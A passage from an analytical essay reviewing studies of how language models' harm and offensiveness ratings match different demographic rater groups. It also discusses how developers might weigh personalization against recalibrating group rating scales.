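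Brown and colleagues express the demographic effects as probabilities between 0.46 and 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference. These appear to be converted regression coefficients. If so, they correspond to odds ratios from 0.85 to 1.22, a range that includes the 0.89 Alipour and colleagues found for Black raters. The effects in the two studies are therefore similar in size, although Alipour and colleagues warn of bias against Black people and Brown and colleagues see little cause for concern.

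Human disagreement has a strong effect partly because it limits how many raters a model can match. If nine out of ten raters call a comment toxic, a model that also calls it toxic matches nine of them. If the raters split five to five, the model matches five whatever it answers. The level of disagreement doesn't show which raters the model matches.

Average agreement rates can also hide a strong lean toward one group. Suppose Black and White raters agree about 90 of 100 comments and take opposite sides on the other ten. A model that always gives the White raters' answer matches them 100% of the time and Black raters 90% of the time. The gap is only 10 points, even though the model sides with White raters in every dispute. To detect this, a regression needs a term that lets the effect of race grow with disagreement, and the regressions that Brown and colleagues describe have no such term.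 They did check that the demographic results stayed much the same when they removed disagreement from the regression, but that doesn't test whether the effect of race grows with disagreement.

They also combined all non-White raters into one group, which may explain the reversal in NLPositionality. The version of that dataset that Alipour and colleagues used has nearly three times as many ratings from Asian raters as from Black raters, and GPT-4o mini correlated far better with the Asian raters.

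Movva and colleagues looked at individual raters in DICES, where the demographic groups were too small to compare reliably. GPT-4's safety ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the average of all 112 raters, higher than the typical individual rater's (0.51) but lower than that of the average of three random raters (0.72). GPT-4's agreement with individual raters varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.107. Within groups defined by race and gender, the standard deviation ranged from 0.075 among Latina women to 0.132 among Asian men. Little of this variation is due to chance, because each person rated 350 conversations, enough to estimate a correlation to within about 0.05. A rater's race and gender are therefore weak predictors of how well GPT-4 agrees with that rater.

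Movva and colleagues also asked GPT-4 which of two racial groups would find a conversation less safe. Its answers had almost no correlation with the measured differences between the groups. Noise in those measurements weakens this as evidence that GPT-4 can't predict group differences. With 25 raters in each group and a third of ratings unsafe, chance alone makes the gap on a single conversation vary by about 13 percentage points. Even perfect predictions of both groups' views would therefore have shown only a limited correlation.

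All these studies tested models from 2023 and 2024 that developers have since replaced. The studies are now useful as a history of how researchers tested such claims, but they do not show which groups current models match.

### Asking a model to answer as a group member

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 newer open-weight models, including versions of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and OLMo 3. The models rated offensiveness, politeness and intimacy on five-point scales, with and without a demographic profile such as "In terms of race or ethnicity, you are White". The researchers compared the probability a model gave each answer with how often the matching group chose it. Their score is 1 for a perfect match and falls depending on how much probability would have to move, and how far along the scale, to make the two match.

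Without a profile, the models were closest to White and college-educated raters. The White–Black difference averaged 0.089 among base models, which are trained only to continue text, and 0.047 among instruction-tuned models, which are also trained to follow instructions. Here too, the reference for Black raters is often a single person. When Occhipinti and colleagues equalized the number of raters, the gaps shrank, but the order of the groups stayed the same for the instruction-tuned models and most base models.

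Adding a profile should move a model's ratings by as much as the group differs from the average rater. The table compares the two for the instruction-tuned models, converted to points on the five-point scale:

| Task and profile | Group's real difference | Shift in the model's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black | +0.21 | +0.32 |
| Offensiveness, White | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Offensiveness, woman | +0.01 | +0.16 |
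| Politeness, Asian | −0.11 | +0.12 |

The profile for women created a difference that hardly exists among the human raters, and the one for Asian raters moved politeness ratings in the wrong direction. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the shifts are largely unrelated to real group differences, which is too strong for offensiveness. The offensiveness shifts for the five race and gender profiles correlate with the real differences at 0.90, mostly because of the Black profile. For politeness, the correlation is −0.52.

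The Black profile raised offensiveness ratings, which was the right direction, but it worsened the match with Black raters by 0.074. That loss equals about 0.30 points on the five-point scale, nearly the whole shift. A model that started at the average for all raters would have improved, because it would have moved from 0.21 points below Black raters to 0.11 points above them. So before the models received the profile, they were probably already rating most comments at least as high as Black raters did.

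The same mechanism can make a profile look successful. Without profiles, the models' average politeness rating was about 2.5, compared with 3.3 among people. Profiles tended to raise the ratings, which brought them closer to nearly everyone's. But only five of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction the group actually differed. A researcher who measured only how much closer the ratings came could mistake a correction of the models' general strictness for an understanding of the groups.

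More detailed profiles don't solve the problem. Agreement on offensiveness fell most (by 0.087) when the profile combined "woman" and "Black". *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) also reports that adding attributes can reduce agreement between models and people.

### What a personalized model learns

Personalization avoids demographic labels by learning from an individual's own ratings. Li and colleagues tested it on PluriHarms. The models received 100 of the 150 prompts with ratings and predicted each person's ratings (from 0 to 100) of the other 50. In one method, the ratings went straight into the model's instructions. In another, GPT-4.1 first summarized them as a list of the rater's values. The table shows GPT-4.1's average error in points:

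| Information given to the model | Everyone's average ratings | The person's own ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A list of values | 26.0 | 23.3 |
| 100 rated prompts | 25.4 | 19.6 |

The error was 26.3 without any ratings and 38.6 for random guesses. Personalization with rated prompts reduced the error by 5.8 points, or 23%. GPT-5 did about as well (19.5), and the other general models also improved. Newer models now exist, but the problem with interpreting the result applies to them too.

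Li and colleagues suggest that personalized models learn how much weight each person gives to different harms. But a model can also become more accurate by learning that a person favors high numbers. Suppose the average ratings of four new prompts are 20, 40, 60 and 80. One rater ranks the prompts in the same order but uses only the upper part of the scale, and another uses the scale like everyone else but ranks the prompts differently:

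| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Error of the average ratings | Error after adjusting for mean and spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favors high numbers | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 25 | 0 |
| Different ranking | 40 | 20 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 20 |

For the first rater, halving the average ratings and adding 50 gives perfect predictions. A model could learn this rule from earlier ratings without knowing anything about the rater's views on crime, privacy or sex. For the second rater, the rule doesn't help, and only a model that has learned something about the rater's views can improve its predictions.

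A test of whether a model has learned someone's views therefore needs a baseline that accounts for the mean and spread of that person's ratings. Researchers could fit a straight line from the model's non-personalized predictions to the person's 100 known ratings, then use that line to predict their ratings of the other 50 prompts. If the personalized model beat this baseline, it would have learned which content the person considers relatively worse. The results table in PluriHarms has no such baseline. It labels only random guessing as a baseline, and its comparison with everyone's average ratings ignores how individuals use the scale. The paper therefore shows that personalization improves predictions, but not how much of the 5.8-point improvement comes from raters' values.

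The lists of values reduced the error by only 2.7 points, compared with 5.8 for the rated prompts. Li and colleagues infer that the lists miss some of the factors behind people's judgments. Scale habits may be among them, because the instructions for writing a list called for general values and beliefs, not the numbers a person usually gives. Even the 2.7-point reduction may come partly from capturing a rater's strictness, if a list described the rater as very cautious.

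A similar problem affects the comparison with specialized safety models. WildGuard, a classifier that labels prompts safe or unsafe, had an error of 40.3 points, worse than random guessing. Using its estimated probabilities instead of its yes-or-no labels reduced the error to 36.4 points. A yes-or-no answer counts as 0 or 100, so it is far from any rating in the middle even if the classifier ranks the prompts well.

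Beating the baseline would still not completely separate values from response styles, because the baseline, like a DIF test, can't distinguish a general concern about harm from a habit of choosing high numbers.

### Which forms of pluralism need a common scale?

The three forms of pluralistic alignment that Sorensen and colleagues distinguish depend on ratings in different ways.

Under Overton pluralism, an answer counts as reasonable if there is some evidence for it, even if inconclusive, or if a substantial part of the population agrees with it. If asked whether a joke about a religion is harmful, an Overton pluralistic model would explain why some people think so and others don't. This requires evidence that people sincerely hold each view, but it doesn't require comparing one group's rating of 4 with another's 3. The rating scale matters only if developers use a cutoff to decide what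 counts as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly chosen range of answers can create a false balance between weak and strong positions.

A steerable model, which takes on a requested perspective, doesn't need a common scale either if the request describes a principle, such as "treat medical advice strictly". But if the request names a group and developers define its perspective from the group's ratings, the model may also learn how the group tends to use the rating scale. Sorensen and colleagues also warn of stereotyping when the perspective is too broad. The results of Occhipinti and colleagues support this concern, since the profile for women raised offensiveness ratings although real women's ratings were average.

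A distributionally pluralistic model copies a population's distribution of answers. If the model is meant to represent values and not only to predict survey answers, the ratings must be comparable across groups. They must also be comparable if developers combine several groups' ratings into one distribution, because combining them treats a 4 as the same judgment whoever gives it.

Sorensen and colleagues recommend comparing whole distributions instead of averages. Occhipinti and colleagues give an example in which four men rated a comment 2, 2, 3 and 3, while four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5, but one woman found the comment very offensive and none of the men did. Instruction-tuned models are badly suited to matching such a split because they put most of their probability on one or two answers. On a measure of spread where 1 means all five answers are equally likely,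 they averaged 0.27, compared with 0.92 for base models.

A model can match a population as a whole without matching the groups in it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example in which 80% of one group and 20% of another choose option A. If the groups are equally large, a model that reverses these percentages still gets the overall figure of 50% right, even though it is off by 60 percentage points for each group. Wu and Bodhwani also point out that predicting individuals well does not show that a system represents the population. A personalized model could be accurate for all its current users even if none of them came from a particular minority.

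### The costs of the two mistakes

Suppose a developer blocks a reply for any group that rates its harm above 3 out of 5. Group A rates one reply 2.8 and group B rates it 3.2. The developer can use the ratings as they are, which blocks the reply for group B, or can subtract 0.4 from group B's ratings and allow it.

If the gap comes from a response style, using the raw ratings trains the model on how group B uses the scale. People in group B then lose access to a reply that they consider no worse than group A does, and to every other such reply near the cutoff. If the gap comes from values, subtracting 0.4 discards the additional harm that people in group B saw and reported. The first mistake is more likely to be discovered, because users complain about unnecessary refusals. Nobody has a reason to check for the second, because the corrected ratings make the groups appear to agree.

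Let q be the probability that the gap reflects values, H the cost of training on a habit and V the cost of overriding a real objection. On average, subtracting the gap costs q × V, and keeping it costs (1 − q) × H. Subtracting is therefore better only if

q < H / (H + V)

If overriding a real objection is three times as bad as leaving a measurement artifact in place, the developer should subtract the gap only if the chance that it reflects values is below 25%. If the two errors are equally bad, the limit is 50%. How bad each error is depends on the content. Wrongly refusing to explain a drug's side effects may do more harm than wrongly allowing a mild joke, and allowing a dehumanizing insult may do more harm than refusing a harmless one. Groups can also disagree about these harms, so using the formula still requires a moral judgment.

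If neutral vignettes such as the gray squares suggested that a response style explained 0.1 points of the gap, the developer could subtract only that amount and keep the other 0.3 points until better evidence was available.

### Represent, rewrite or recalibrate

How a developer should respond to a gap between groups' ratings depends on what explains it. If groups hold different values, the developer can represent the difference by personalizing the model, presenting several views or reporting results separately for each group. If groups interpret the question differently, the developer should rewrite the question and collect new ratings. In the image study, for example, some raters judged the prompt instead of the picture. A model personalized on their ratings would learn to withhold harmless pictures from them. If groups use the scale differently, the developer can recalibrate their ratings.

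Rewriting the question first makes sense because a pilot study with clearer instructions costs little and can help explain the gap between groups. If the gap disappears, the groups probably read the original question differently, although raters can also infer from clearer instructions which harms the researchers want them to report. If the gap remains, it could come from values or response styles. Personalization would then preserve the gap, while recalibration would remove it.

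Critics can object that recalibration imposes the majority's scale on everyone else. Suppose 80% of raters belong to group A and give an average rating of 2.5, while the other 20% belong to group B and give an average of 3.0. If the developer shifts both groups to the overall average of 2.6, group A's ratings rise by 0.1 and group B's fall by 0.4. Group B's ratings change more only because the group is smaller. The developer could instead shift both groups to the midpoint of 2.75, changing each group's ratings by 0.25, or convert group A's ratings to group B's scale.

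These choices don't change how either group ranks the replies, but they can change what the model does. If the developer keeps the cutoff fixed at 2.9, a typical reply passes on a scale centered at 2.6 or 2.75 but is blocked on group B's scale. So the objection is right that the choice of scale favors someone, unless the developer adjusts the cutoff to match the scale.

Leaving the ratings uncorrected also favors some groups over others. Suppose two people disagree equally strongly with the average view of a reply, in opposite directions, and one answers 5 while the other answers 2. Their average is 3.5 instead of 3 only because the first person uses the end of the scale. In a pooled dataset, groups that use the ends of the scale therefore have more influence than groups that stay near the middle. A majority's ratings dominate the average with or without a correction.

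A developer can limit the damage by keeping the raw ratings and checking which decisions depend on the correction. In the example with cutoffs at 3, a reply that group B rates 4.5 is still blocked after the developer subtracts 0.4, and a reply rated 2 is still allowed. The decision changes only for replies that group B rates between 3 and 3.4. Those are few enough that the developer could ask people in group B directly whether the model should give them.
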